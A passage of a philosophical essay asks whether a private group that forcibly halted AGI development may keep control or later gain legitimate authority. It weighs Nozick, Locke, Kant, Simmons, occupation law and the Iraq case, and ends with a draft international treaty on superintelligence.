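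Nozick gives the dominant agency some special standing because many people have chosen it to act for them. The group that stopped AGI development has no such clients. Simmons points out that, by Nozick's theory, a minimal state that imposed itself entirely by force would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects. The group would therefore have the same right to enforce the ban as any other group of people.

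### When the justification runs out

The tribunal that dated the end of Argentina's crisis to April 2003 treated necessity as temporary. The moral version of this rule is stricter, because the group must be able to justify its control at every moment. Its past success would not justify keeping that control, just as saving a patient's life does not entitle a surgeon to perform an unnecessary operation later.

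In an example with invented numbers, control by the group lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the first year. The benefit halves each year after that because governments and developers build their own safeguards. Control also does harm equivalent to 2 percentage points of risk each year, including the extra weight that a lesser-evil justification gives to harming bystanders.

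| Year | Risk averted | Cost of control | Balance for the year | Balance since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | +3 | +11 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 | +11.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 | +10.75 |

The justification lapses in the fourth year, when control starts to do more harm than good. But the group's overall record still looks excellent, since it has averted 18.75 points of risk and caused 8 points of harm. If the benefit went on halving, the total benefit would exceed the total harm until the tenth year, when the group would have averted slightly less than 20 points and caused 20. A group that defended itself by its overall record could therefore hold on for six years too long without saying anything false.

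The justification can also lapse sooner. Suppose that in the third year a treaty organisation could take over and avert 2 points of risk while causing 1 point of harm. Its balance would be +1, better than the group's +0.5. The group's control would then be unnecessary, even though it was still doing more good than harm.

The benefit might not shrink. Better algorithms make dangerous runs cheaper every year, so the risk that the group averts could rise, and the justification for ending such runs could last for the whole decade or longer. After a lapse, the group should leave gradually if a sudden departure would set off a scramble to train the largest possible models. Its control in the fourth year therefore has to be better than an orderly handover, which is a harder test than being better than chaos.

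### Who decides that it has run out

Nobody can measure the 1.25 points in the fourth year. If the group estimates 2.5 points, as in the year before, it will conclude that it should stay. Experience won't correct the error, because the year would end without a catastrophe whether the ban was successful or pointless.

The group also has strong incentives to estimate high. When control ends, its members may lose their importance and perhaps, if they are prosecuted, their freedom. Even members who care about neither have a reason to hold on. If they let go and a catastrophe follows, everyone will know they let go too early, but if they hold on two years too long, quite possibly nobody will ever find out. Conscientious members may feel this pressure more than cynical ones.

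In the fourth year, the group is in much the same position as the absolute monarchs Locke criticised in the *Second Treatise of Government*. Locke thought government was the proper remedy for a state of nature because people are bad judges in their own case. Self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish too harshly. But he added that absolute monarchs "are but men", and that a monarch whom nobody may question is also a judge in his own case, with far more power to do harm. He preferred the state of nature to such a monarchy, because there nobody has to submit to another's unjust will and anyone who judges wrongly has to answer to the rest of mankind.

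The group could avoid being the only judge of whether its control is necessary. Before it acts, or soon afterwards, it could state publicly what evidence would lead it to give up control and name outsiders to decide whether that evidence exists. This wouldn't give the outsiders authority over anyone, because the group has none to give. The arrangement would do little good if the group could dismiss them whenever it disliked their answer.

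### Drawing lines

A group that enforces a ban on AGI development has to define what the ban covers. The original training runs may have been so reckless that nobody who understood the danger could have defended them, but by the fifth year of the ban the group has to deal with less obvious cases. Suppose twenty laboratories each want to train a medium-sized model. One such model would add too little risk to justify stopping it by force, but all twenty together would add too much, and the world can safely bear at most ten.

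Nozick discusses a case with the same structure, in which each of many private enforcers is harmless alone but together they endanger everyone. He thinks that others may act against their combined activity, but that nobody, "however dominant", is entitled to choose which enforcers may continue. An association has only the rights its members transferred to it, and no individual had a right to choose on everyone's behalf. The enforcers could agree to draw lots for a limited number of places, but each would do best to stay out of the agreement and carry on while the others held back. If all the places were full, nothing about a newcomer's activity would justify forbidding it rather than someone else's.

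A defender of the group could reply that if it may stop ten of the twenty runs, it must also be allowed to choose which ten. In an emergency that seems right, since drawing lots is better than letting everyone die. But anyone else may choose too. If a government picks a different ten, the two may together stop all twenty runs, or fight over which runs to stop. And a laboratory that the group rejects has not yet wronged anyone by wanting to do what ten others are doing. Its run becomes wrong only if somebody can make one allocation binding on everyone, which takes a power in Hohfeld's sense that a liberty to stop dangerous runs doesn't include.

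Morality alone does not determine the exact limit on computing. Someone who drives through a village at ninety miles an hour does wrong whether or not there is a speed limit, but nobody could work out from morality alone that thirty is allowed and thirty-one is not. A low computing threshold would block harmless work such as the university's flood model, and a high one would let some dangerous runs through. People who agree about the facts could reasonably choose different thresholds, and the right range will move as algorithms improve. A list of permitted research is even harder to draw up, because somebody has to decide how much risk is worth taking for a cancer drug or a better understanding of the brain.

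The group might say that it is only warning people what it will do, not making rules. Such a warning can be useful, and a group can give one without having any authority. Nozick lets the dominant agency publish a list of procedures that it knows to be unreliable and will act against. But he doesn't let it require everyone to get its approval in advance and punish people for using any procedure it hasn't approved. He argues that no individual has the right to do this, so no association of individuals has it either.

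A licensing system requires laboratories to get approval in advance, so the group that runs it treats an unlicensed laboratory as a wrongdoer, however safe its work. A group that only issues warnings still has to justify stopping each run by the danger of that run, and it wrongs the laboratory if the run was harmless and the group could have found this out.

The group's threshold could still give laboratories a good reason to stay below it if their rivals would follow them in exceeding it, but that reason comes from what the rivals would do, not from the group's order. Kant thought that people need a common public authority because somebody has to settle questions like these. That supports having some legislator, but the group would need a further argument to show that it should be that legislator.

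### If the act is useless without control

A stop only postpones the danger if nobody follows it up. A defender can therefore argue that if the group was right to act at all, it must also have been entitled to the control needed to make acting worthwhile.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth 10. Stopping the runs causes a loss of 50. If the group then gives up control, the risk falls by 3 points. If it keeps control, the risk falls by 25 points, but keeping control causes a further loss of 60.

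| What the group does | Gain | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the runs and goes home | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Stops the runs and keeps control | 250 | 110 | +140 |

With these numbers, stopping the runs is worthwhile only if control follows, so we can't tell whether the group was right to stop them until we know whether it may keep control. The defender's argument is circular because it infers a right to control from the assumption that the group was right to stop the runs. Similarly, signing a contract for a house doesn't give a man the right to rob a bank, even if he can't pay for the house any other way.

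The group needs much less than a right to rule, however, because its permission to end dangerous runs also covers new ones. Suppose that ending new dangerous runs, with no licences or lists of permitted research, removes 12 points of risk and adds 20 to the cost. The gain is 120 and the total cost is 70, so the group was right to act and needs no further control to justify its action. If ending new runs removes only 6 points, the balance is −10, and a defender of the action would have to count benefits from control that the group may not be entitled to exercise.

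### Could and would

Whether to count such benefits depends partly on an unresolved dispute in ethics. According to Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, the dispute is about whether facts about what a person would freely do help determine what she ought to do. Actualists think they do, while possibilists think what matters is the best course of action open to her, whether or not she would follow it through.

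The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job interview. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job at all. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she wouldn't write them. Actualists therefore say she should decline, while possibilists say she should agree, because writing the comments is up to her.

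The group's three options rank in the same order. Suppose that it could keep control for as long as the danger required but would in fact lose its nerve and leave after a month. An actualist would tell it to leave the runs alone, since acting would lead to an outcome worth −20. A possibilist would tell it to stop the runs and stay. The two would also disagree if the group could hand over control at the right time but would cling to it until the harm exceeded the good. The actualist would again tell it not to begin.

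According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on her supposed obligation may bring about the worst outcome of all. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from obligations merely because they have bad characters. In one of the entry's examples, actualism implies that a murderer should kill one person today if he will otherwise kill ten tomorrow, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

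That example matters if the control that makes the group's act worthwhile is itself wrong. Suppose the group would rule people unjustly, without even a lesser-evil justification, and its members know this. An actualist who looks only at the balance of +140 has to say that they should stop the runs, which would let them use their own future wrongdoing as a reason to act now. A possibilist who treats unjust rule as impermissible would say that the best course left to them is to do nothing, because stopping the runs and going home comes out at −20. The possibilist seems right here, since a person shouldn't be able to justify an act by promising to do something wrong afterwards.

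On Jackson and Pargetter's view, obligations depend on which options are being compared. The professor ought to agree and write the comments, but if the choice is only between agreeing and declining, she ought to decline. Their view gives up the natural principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It implies that the group that would cling to power ought to stop the runs and hand over in time, and also that it ought not to stop the runs. This isn't much help to someone who has to decide right away. Timmerman and Cohen therefore add a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account, so that she sometimes practically ought to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. A group that knows it would cling to power would then have a practical reason not to stop the runs, but could not claim its weakness as an innocent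 excuse.

Actualists and possibilists agree more about what outsiders should do. Many possibilists accept that a friend who knows the professor's habits should advise her to decline, because the friend also ought to bring about the best result available to him. So even if the group's own obligations depend on what it could do, an official deciding whether to support it should consider what it probably would do. Groups with enormous power and no superior have rarely handed it back on time.

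The group can narrow the disagreement between actualists and possibilists by changing what it would later do. Many actualists count an option as available if the person can ensure it now by forming the right intention. If the group arranges before it acts for its control to end unless outsiders renew it, it can ensure that it both acts and hands over control, and actualists and possibilists can both recommend doing so. If the group could have made this arrangement but chose not to, its later claim that it had no alternative but to stay in control is much less convincing.

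### Control without title

Armies often control places they have no right to rule, so lawyers have had to work out what an army may do there. Locke had already addressed the moral question in the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government*, where he says that conquest is as far from setting up a government "as demolishing an house is from building a new one". He argues that even a conqueror who fought a just war gains no dominion over the people who didn't oppose him, or over the descendants of those who did. If the group is like a just conqueror, its victory gives it no right to rule the university with the flood model, because the university never threatened anybody.

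An army that occupies a city has duties to the people who live there. Article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations applies when the authority of the legitimate power has "in fact passed into the hands of the occupant". The occupier must do everything it can to restore and ensure public order and civil life, and must respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". These duties come from control alone, so they are the same for a liberator and an aggressor. *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse* (Fox, 2012) explains that the law treats the occupier as a temporary trustee that does not take over the ousted government's power to legislate.

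The occupier may still change the law where its own security or the administration of the territory requires it, and it need not enforce local laws that violate fundamental human rights. It may not make reforms that are unrelated to those needs and meant to outlast the occupation. Israel's Supreme Court applied a similar limit in 1979, when it held that a military government may not, for military purposes, create conditions in its area that it intends from the start to last beyond military rule.

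If the group adopted these limits, it could override a law that protected dangerous training runs, because leaving that law in force would defeat the purpose that justified the group's control. It could not rewrite patent law or reorganise universities. It would also acquire duties it might not have expected, such as keeping hospitals running if its control over the world's large computers affected them.

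The Hague Regulations are only a partial precedent. They apply to states at war, and an occupier's limited power to make law comes from rules that states accepted beforehand. Nobody has accepted rules that give the group such a power. Time also complicates the comparison. Adam Roberts, a scholar of international relations whom Fox quotes, observes that a long occupation raises practical problems that temporary measures can't solve. An occupier that stays for decades therefore has a better and better excuse to legislate. The group would have the same excuse in the eighth year, when new kinds of chips and algorithms had made its original rules obsolete.

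### Iraq and the temptation to reform

Iraq was the largest recent test of these limits. After the invasion in 2003, the United States and Britain governed the country through the Coalition Provisional Authority. That March, Britain's attorney general had advised the prime minister that "wide-ranging reforms of governmental and administrative structures would not be lawful". In May the Authority claimed all executive, legislative and judicial power, and over the next fourteen months it issued decrees on subjects ranging from the banking system to traffic laws.

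On 22 May 2003 the Security Council passed Resolution 1483, which called on everyone concerned to comply with the Hague Regulations and said that Iraqis must govern themselves soon. Lawyers still disagree about whether it also authorised the Authority's reforms. The argument that it did depends on the premise that the Council may depart from international law when it uses its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which *Existentialism in Iraq* (Zwanenburg 2004) examines. If the premise is right, the Council could permit the occupiers to do what Article 43 forbids, but the occupiers could not give themselves that permission.

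Other lawyers defended the reforms without relying on the Council. Roberts introduced the term "transformative occupation" for occupations whose stated purpose is to change a failed or tyrannical state. Conserving the existing laws makes sense when a bad occupier takes over a decent country, but the occupiers of Iraq claimed to be replacing a dictatorship with democracy and human rights. Supporters of such reforms argued that the old rule had become obsolete and that states had long ignored it.

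Fox thinks they exaggerated. He counts nineteen occupations since 1945 by states acting without a UN mandate, and finds that only four, including those of Germany, Japan and Austria after the Second World War, involved a thorough liberal and democratic transformation. Six others, such as Indonesia's occupation of East Timor, brought illiberal changes, and the remaining nine changed little. In 1949 the United States proposed a treaty text that would have given occupiers almost unlimited freedom to rewrite criminal law, but other states rejected it.

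His main reason for keeping the old rule is that states don't trust one another to judge when a country needs reform. They fear that an occupier will use good causes as pretexts, and they fear this even when a particular occupier is sincere. Changes made during a long occupation can also be hard to reverse, because people get used to the new institutions. Ten years of licensing could have a similar effect on science. Researchers would have moved to permitted fields, students would never have learned the forbidden ones, and the next government would inherit a research community shaped by the group's list.

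A defender of transformative occupation could answer that leaving terrible laws in place is also a choice, and that a rule made for nineteenth-century armies shouldn't protect a tyrant's legal code. This is somewhat convincing where reform would end torture or arbitrary arrest, and the law already allows an occupier not to enforce laws that permit them. It is less convincing for the group, whose whole purpose in intervening is to change how the world develops AI. The group resembles an army that invaded a country in order to reform it, and such an army has the strongest motive to call every reform necessary.

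Iraq's occupiers had to answer to the Council about how long they could stay. In October 2003 the Council asked for a timetable for a new constitution and elections, and in June 2004 it declared in Resolution 1546 that the occupation would end by 30 June. The Council was hardly independent of the two main occupiers, who had vetoes and helped to write these resolutions. But they still had to persuade other governments and publicly commit to an end date, whereas the group can stay for another year without asking anyone.

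## How the actor could acquire authority afterwards

In the sixth year of the ban, the group still has no right to rule anyone, but it might acquire one. Most governments began with some mixture of force and fraud. In *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, Copp (1999) imagines a drug-smuggling cartel that overthrows an elected government and rules under its own constitution. Winning the coup doesn't give the cartel a right to rule. But if the smugglers' grandchildren gradually introduce democracy and civil rights, Copp thinks their state could plausibly become as legitimate as the one the cartel overthrew.

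The group starts from a better position than the cartel, because by assumption it was right to act. But something must still happen after the takeover to give people a duty to obey it. Governing well isn't enough. Copp points out that the cartel might serve people's goals just as efficiently as the old government did, and that we have no right to do many of the things we are good at.

### Consent

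Locke thought that a government has a right to obedience only from people who have freely consented to it. In the chapter on conquest in the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that people already under a conqueror's rule can't give this consent until they are "in a full state of liberty to chuse their government and governors", or at least live under standing laws that they or their representatives have freely accepted. He adds that extorted promises don't bind, just as a traveller who hands his purse to a robber at gunpoint doesn't give the robber a right to it.

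Suppose the group asks every laboratory to sign an agreement to follow its rules. Locke holds that a promise extorted by force "without right" doesn't bind, so whether a laboratory is bound by its signature depends on what the group threatened. The group is entitled to stop dangerous training runs even without an agreement. A company that signs because the group would otherwise keep stopping its dangerous runs has therefore faced no wrongful threat, and its promise might hold. But if a university signs to save its harmless flood model, the threat was wrongful and the promise doesn't bind it. Many laboratories wouldn't know which kind of threat had persuaded them, so the group would have to leave harmless research alone whether or not anyone signed.

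Even free consent binds only the people who give it. If eighty of the hundred laboratories able to train dangerous models sign, the group gains authority over those eighty. It can limit their computing, and they must comply even if they think the limit is a little too low. The group still has only its original permission to act towards the other twenty, which probably include the laboratories that worry it most.

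Some philosophers look for consent in ordinary behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Peter Steinberger counts calling the fire department or sending a child to a public school as active participation in the state. On this view, a laboratory might consent to the group's rule by applying for a licence. But a laboratory that can apply nowhere else hasn't chosen to be ruled by the group, just as someone whose house is burning doesn't choose a government by calling the only fire department. Harry Beran would have states ask openly for consent and offer a way out to people who refuse, such as emigration or a territory reserved for dissenters. The group could ask for consent, but it couldn't offer such a territory, because an AI that escaped from there would threaten everyone else.

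Popular support alone would not give the group authority. Simmons objects that people have often come to believe in the rights of rulers who simply held irresistible power over them, and that a regime could create this belief by indoctrination. By the tenth year, many young engineers will always have needed the group's permission to work. They may sincerely regard it as their government, but their belief is weak evidence that it has any right to govern.

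David Estlund has proposed a way to get authority without anyone's actual consent. Consent doesn't count if it would be wrong to give it, as when someone agrees to be a slave. Estlund argues that refusal likewise doesn't count if it would be wrong to refuse. In his example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger to do as she says. If it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, he is under her authority whether he agrees or not.

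In the first weeks after the stop, the group may be in much the same position as the flight attendant. Nobody else is coordinating anything, and a laboratory that refused to pause for inspection might be doing wrong. Estlund's critics ask why the passenger's duty can't come directly from the needs of the injured, rather than from consent. Even if Estlund is right, the attendant's authority covers only the rescue, and once the ambulances arrive the passenger does nothing wrong by ignoring her. Similarly, the group's authority would end once a government was ready to inspect its own laboratories.

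### Benefits nobody asked for

Most people who lived through the ban would not have consented to anything, but they would have benefited if it prevented a catastrophe. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls took up the idea and called it the duty of fair play. Someone who enjoys the benefits without doing their share is a free rider.

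Fair play applies surprisingly well to the ban. Suppose that for five years, laboratories around the world have stayed below a limit on computing, and universities have given up harmless models because nobody could tell harmless runs from dangerous ones. A university that now exceeds the limit to train a flood model benefits from safety that others made possible by giving up models just as harmless. M. B. E. Smith objected that fairness matters only when breaking a rule hurts someone or damages the enterprise. Richard Dagger replied that a shirker wrongs the people who cooperated even if nobody is worse off. If Dagger is right, the university has a reason to keep to the limit whether or not its own run is dangerous.

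But the university owes this duty to the other laboratories, which held back, and not to the group, which made them do so. If the other laboratories decided to let the university go ahead, or chose a different enforcer, the group would have no grounds for complaint. They could also appoint the group to act for them, and it would then have whatever authority they gave it. It is also unclear whether laboratories that hold back only because the group would stop them are cooperating at all.

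Nozick objects that the principle of fair play would let people put others in their debt just by giving them things. He imagines neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign each adult a day to run it. A resident who has sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to take part surely doesn't have to give up a day when their turn comes.

George Klosko, the main defender of fair play today, replies that broadcasts are too trivial to create a duty. He thinks people can owe their share of the burden of providing goods they never accepted if the goods are indispensable and worth that burden, and if the benefits and burdens are shared fairly. Survival is indispensable, and for most people it would be worth the burden of a ban. The group would have more trouble with fairness. If it followed MIRI's 2017 plan and used its own AGI to stop everyone else's, it would be keeping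 for itself what it forbade to others.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. Nobody can decline public order or national defence, so receiving them doesn't create an obligation. A person might accept such a benefit by thinking it worth the burdens and knowing that other people's cooperation provides it. Simmons doubts that many citizens meet the second condition, since most think they have bought these goods from the government with their taxes. People living under the ban would be even less likely to meet it. Those who believed in the danger would probably credit the group rather than other people's cooperation, and those who didn't would think they had received no benefit.

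A. D. M. Walker bases political obligation on gratitude instead. He argues that people who benefit from someone have a duty not to act against that person's interests. Since every citizen benefits from the state and breaking the law is against its interests, he concludes that gratitude requires citizens to obey. Simmons objects that we owe gratitude only to those who help us intentionally and make a significant sacrifice to do so, and he thinks institutions can't do this.

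The group meets Simmons's condition better than any government does, because its members may have risked prison to protect strangers. Survivors might well owe them something. Klosko thinks debts of this kind are too weak to support a duty to obey the law, since other considerations would often override them. Walker replies that Socrates accepted a death sentence partly because of what he owed Athens, and that our debt can be a smaller one of the same sort.

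But the university's flood model doesn't harm anything the group was trying to protect. The university would disappoint the group's members only if they wanted obedience for its own sake, and gratitude for a rescue doesn't include a duty to satisfy that wish. Some people might also reasonably feel no gratitude at all. In the earlier invented numbers, the stop lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, so in ninety-six cases out of a hundred it didn't affect whether a catastrophe happened. It disrupted hospitals and delayed drugs in every case, and some people would have lost relatives to those delays.

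### Duties to protect other people

If Klosko's conditions create a duty because the goods are so important, fairness may explain little of that duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises this suspicion, which Simmons shares. The duty may simply be a natural one, which people have whether or not they have agreed to or received anything. Rawls dropped fair play as an account of ordinary citizens' obligations and argued instead that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and to comply with those that apply to them.

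The group's regime isn't just in this sense while it judges its own cases and gives outsiders no say. Even if it reformed, published its rules and set up independent hearings, Simmons would answer that a duty to promote justice is a duty to support all just institutions. That duty doesn't tie anyone to a particular one, and people can carry it out without becoming anyone's subject. He mentions the American pilots who went to China and England to help resist the Japanese and the Germans. Similarly, a laboratory in Kenya that wanted to help prevent extinction could support a treaty organisation instead of the group.

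The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the natural duty against this argument. He argues that people who live side by side need one institution to settle their claims against each other, so they have a special duty to the one that actually does so where they live. An AI that escapes human control anywhere threatens everyone, so for this purpose the whole world lives side by side. This is a good argument for having a single body to deal with dangerous AI, but governments are also already in place, usually for much longer than the group.

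Copp adds that the duty would cover too few laws. It may require people to obey laws that justice depends on, but not to get a permit before selling books on a street corner. The group could use it to support a ban on dangerous training runs, which people should respect anyway, but not to support its licences for everything else.

Christopher Wellman starts instead from the duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. A man who needs a stranger's boat to reach a drowning child may take it without asking, and the owner would be wrong to stop him. Wellman thinks that a state rescues people from the dangers of life without law, and that it can do this only if everyone does their part. He concludes that citizens have to obey for the sake of others, even if they would rather do without the state's protection themselves. He defends this view in *Is There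 a Duty to Obey the Law?*, where Simmons denies that this or any other argument for a duty to obey succeeds.

The duty of rescue probably supports the group's early demands better than gratitude or fair play does. It explains why a company should accept a heavy loss, since almost any loss is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, and why the company has this duty even if it is indifferent to the danger. But the duty doesn't give the group general authority, just as a man who takes a boat to save a drowning child doesn't gain authority over the harbour. He may keep the boat only until the child is safe, and if a lifeguard arrives who can do the rescue better, the owner has no duty to leave the boat with him.

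A defender might also appeal to the group's expertise. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following its directives. But Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this applies only where people can judge the authority's performance, and a successful ban would leave them no catastrophe to judge it by. Superior knowledge alone isn't enough either, and Estlund calls inferring a right to command from it the "expert/boss fallacy".

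### The Kantian argument for a common authority

Immanuel Kant thought that people have a duty to live under a common authority even if they have promised nothing and received no benefit. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he starts from everyone's equal right to freedom. One person can't give her neighbour a duty just by announcing a rule, because the neighbour would then be subject to her private will. But people who can't avoid affecting one another need shared rules.

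Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher who has reconstructed Kant's argument, emphasises that well-meaning people would have this problem too. No one person is entitled to make the rules, nobody has to hold back without some assurance that others will too, and when two people disagree about how a rule applies, each would be the judge in her own case. People solve these problems together by setting up a legislature, an executive and courts.

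The race to AGI illustrates the problem. Each laboratory thinks its own models are safe, and several would slow down if they were sure the others would too, but none has the right to set a limit for the rest. A laboratory that rejects every common regulator leaves the others dependent on its goodwill, even if it never trains anything dangerous. Kant thought that a person who refuses a common law wrongs others just by living beside them, and that they may force him to join them in setting one up.

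The political philosopher Anna Stilz uses Kant to defend obedience to states that nobody chose. Mehrwein (2014), in *Stilz and Simmons on Justification, Legitimacy and Coercion*, explains that liberals usually recognise natural duties, such as not killing, and duties that people take on by agreement. Stilz adds duties that have no definite content until a public institution defines them. A limit on computing is an example, since morality alone doesn't settle the number. On Stilz's view, citizens of a sufficiently just and democratic state would have to comply with the limit it chose, even though they never agreed to be citizens.

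The group might now present itself as a provisional government. Kant gives this some support. He held that after a successful revolution people must obey the new government, even if it took power wrongly, because the alternative is to have no law at all. If he is right, laboratories should obey the group until something better replaces it.

But a revolutionary government takes over a legal system, with a legislature and courts, whereas the group has only its own opinions and the means to enforce them. Its orders express only a private will, which Kant said can't bind anyone, and being strong or right doesn't make them public law. The laboratories are also already subject to governments, and the missing law is the one between countries. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that states, unlike individuals, may not be forced under a common law, because they already have lawful constitutions.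 He recommended a voluntary federation.

Kant thought that people could hold land provisionally before there was a state, as long as they were ready to join others in creating a legal order that would settle who owned what. This suggests a better role for the group, which could keep stopping dangerous runs while it worked to set up a common authority, and accept in advance whatever limit that authority chose. Suppose that in the third year ninety governments propose a joint inspectorate with a slightly higher limit than the group's. The group may argue for its own limit, but if it then blocks the inspectorate, it becomes the party refusing to join a shared legal order.

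So under the Kantian argument, the group has a duty to help found a common authority, but that duty doesn't make the group an authority. On this argument, the group would have a stronger claim to authority only if governments had collapsed and it had built working courts and a legislature in their place.

### Simmons's answer, and his concession

Simmons thinks Kant's argument has gaps even for ordinary states. Kant may show that the world needs states, but states can work without every resident's participation. Someone who lives beside a secure society and respects the rights its members have simply as people is at most a minor threat to them. And a duty to join some civil society doesn't by itself require anyone to obey the particular one that claims authority over them.

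The point about minor threats is less reassuring when a single laboratory could endanger everyone. But a laboratory that only refuses to recognise the group's authority threatens nobody. If it trains a dangerous model, anyone may stop it, even without authority over it.

Simmons also concedes that people have an obligation to obey a state, and that the state has a right to rule them, if accepting membership in it is the only way they can fulfil one of their other moral duties. This could support the group's authority if obeying it is ever the only way people can help prevent extinction, which is among their most important duties.

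A laboratory can usually fulfil its duty not to endanger others without accepting anyone's rule. It can stay so far below any dangerous level that nobody needs to allocate it a share of the risk, though it might have to give up harmless projects to do so.

A government is in a harder position because it has a duty to protect its people from extinction and can't do so alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written by four MIRI researchers, estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If these estimates are roughly right, a government can't do its duty without joining some collective arrangement.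 By Simmons's own standard, the arrangement's rules could then bind it.

In the first weeks after the stop, the group might be the only available arrangement, and governments might have to work with it. But the group can't claim authority on that basis if there are no alternatives because it prevents them from starting. Simmons is also writing about membership, which brings rights as well as duties, and the group has so far offered governments only duties.

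### A vote, a mandate or a treaty

The simplest way for the group to acquire authority is for a body that already has some to grant it. Suppose the group organises a worldwide referendum, and 70% of voters want it to stay in charge of AI. Locke thought a majority can bind a minority only within a community that all its members have agreed to join. The people of the world have never formed such a community, so the other 30% could fairly ask why the vote should bind them. Separate votes in each country would be better, since most democracies have established ways of deciding by majority, but they would bind only the countries that voted yes.

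The group would also have to be able to lose the vote. If the choice is between the group and an uncontrolled race, most people might choose the group without wanting it to rule them. The ballot would need to include other possible regulators, and the group would have to commit to leaving if it lost and accept later votes. Copp thinks that even a legitimate state would, with certain provisos, lose its right to rule if an overwhelming majority of its people voted to abolish its constitution.

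A binding resolution of the UN Security Council could create legal duties even for governments that dislike it, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council could set up an agency to regulate AI, as it arranged a civil administration for Kosovo, and the agency could hire the group's inspectors. Their authority would then come from the agency, which could dismiss them. Any of the five permanent members could veto the plan, and critics of the Council would question its moral authority. A mandate to run future inspections also would not amount to approval of the original stop.

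A treaty relies on consent more directly. Under the draft agreement, a coalition of member states would halt progress towards superintelligence before anyone created an AGI able to automate AI research. The agreement classifies training runs by their total number of calculations. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A technical body could change these definitions unless an Executive Council vetoed it.

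The technical body's ability to change the limit would be a power in Hohfeld's sense, because it could change the duties of a state that had joined. Suppose a member's laboratory is planning a run of 8 × 10^23 calculations, and the technical body lowers the upper limit to 5 × 10^23. The member now has a duty to prevent a run that the coalition's authorities could have approved the day before, even if its own experts think the old limit was safe. The group has never been able to change anyone's duties in this way, however many runs it has stopped.

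The quality of the consent still matters. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could amend the agreement by consensus. Other states in the agreement could recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. The draft also relies on the two powers' influence to bring in reluctant states, with economic sanctions if necessary. Under international law, a treaty obtained by unlawful force is void, but economic pressure generally doesn't invalidate one. Someone who takes Locke's chapter on conquest seriously might still think such pressure undermines consent. The agreement would apply to laboratories through their own governments, so its authority over them could be no greater than those governments' authority.

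### Protective force under Article XII

Article XII of the draft agreement gives only states that have joined the right to use force to stop an AI project. The group used such force without permission, and as a private group it couldn't join, so it would gain nothing from the article. It could even become a target if it were itself trying to build superintelligence, because the article allows action against any "State or other actor" doing so.

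A member state may act if it has credible evidence that somebody is carrying out prohibited work aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Under a separate article on suspicions between members, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters hope this is fast enough for other members to wait for a ruling before they use force.

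The article also allows members to use force only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence, and not to take territory, change a government or seize resources. At the start, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publicly explain the purpose of its action, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and promise to stop when stated conditions are met. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, if the other side has verifiably given up the equipment, or if the acting state itself decides that the threat is over. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it wasn't, the Council can call for sanctions against the acting state.

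These limits address several of the group's problems. For example, a member must stop using force once the coalition certifies that the danger has passed, whereas the group alone decides when its own control should end. But if the United States or China used force, it would sit on the Council that reviewed the action. The agreement also sets no maximum length for an action, and "as soon as security permits" could allow a long delay before the public explanation.

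Consent plays its clearest role in what members promise one another. Suppose Norway and Chile have both joined, and Norway disables a secret project in Chile. Chile has already agreed that an action which meets the article's conditions is not aggression, and that it won't retaliate. If Norway broke the conditions, Chile could complain to the Council. If Norway instead disabled a project in New Zealand, which never joined, New Zealand would not have agreed to any of this.

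| | Chile (member) | New Zealand (not a member) |
|---|---|---|
| Has it agreed to the limits on training? | Yes | No |
| Must it admit inspectors if the Council requires it? | Yes | No |
| Has it promised not to retaliate? | Yes | No |
| Does the article allow members to use force against it? | Yes | Yes |

The article describes a non-member's work as being "in violation of" the agreement's rules, but a treaty generally creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Norway and Chile can therefore promise each other not to object to an attack on New Zealand, which hasn't joined, but they can't waive New Zealand's right to object.

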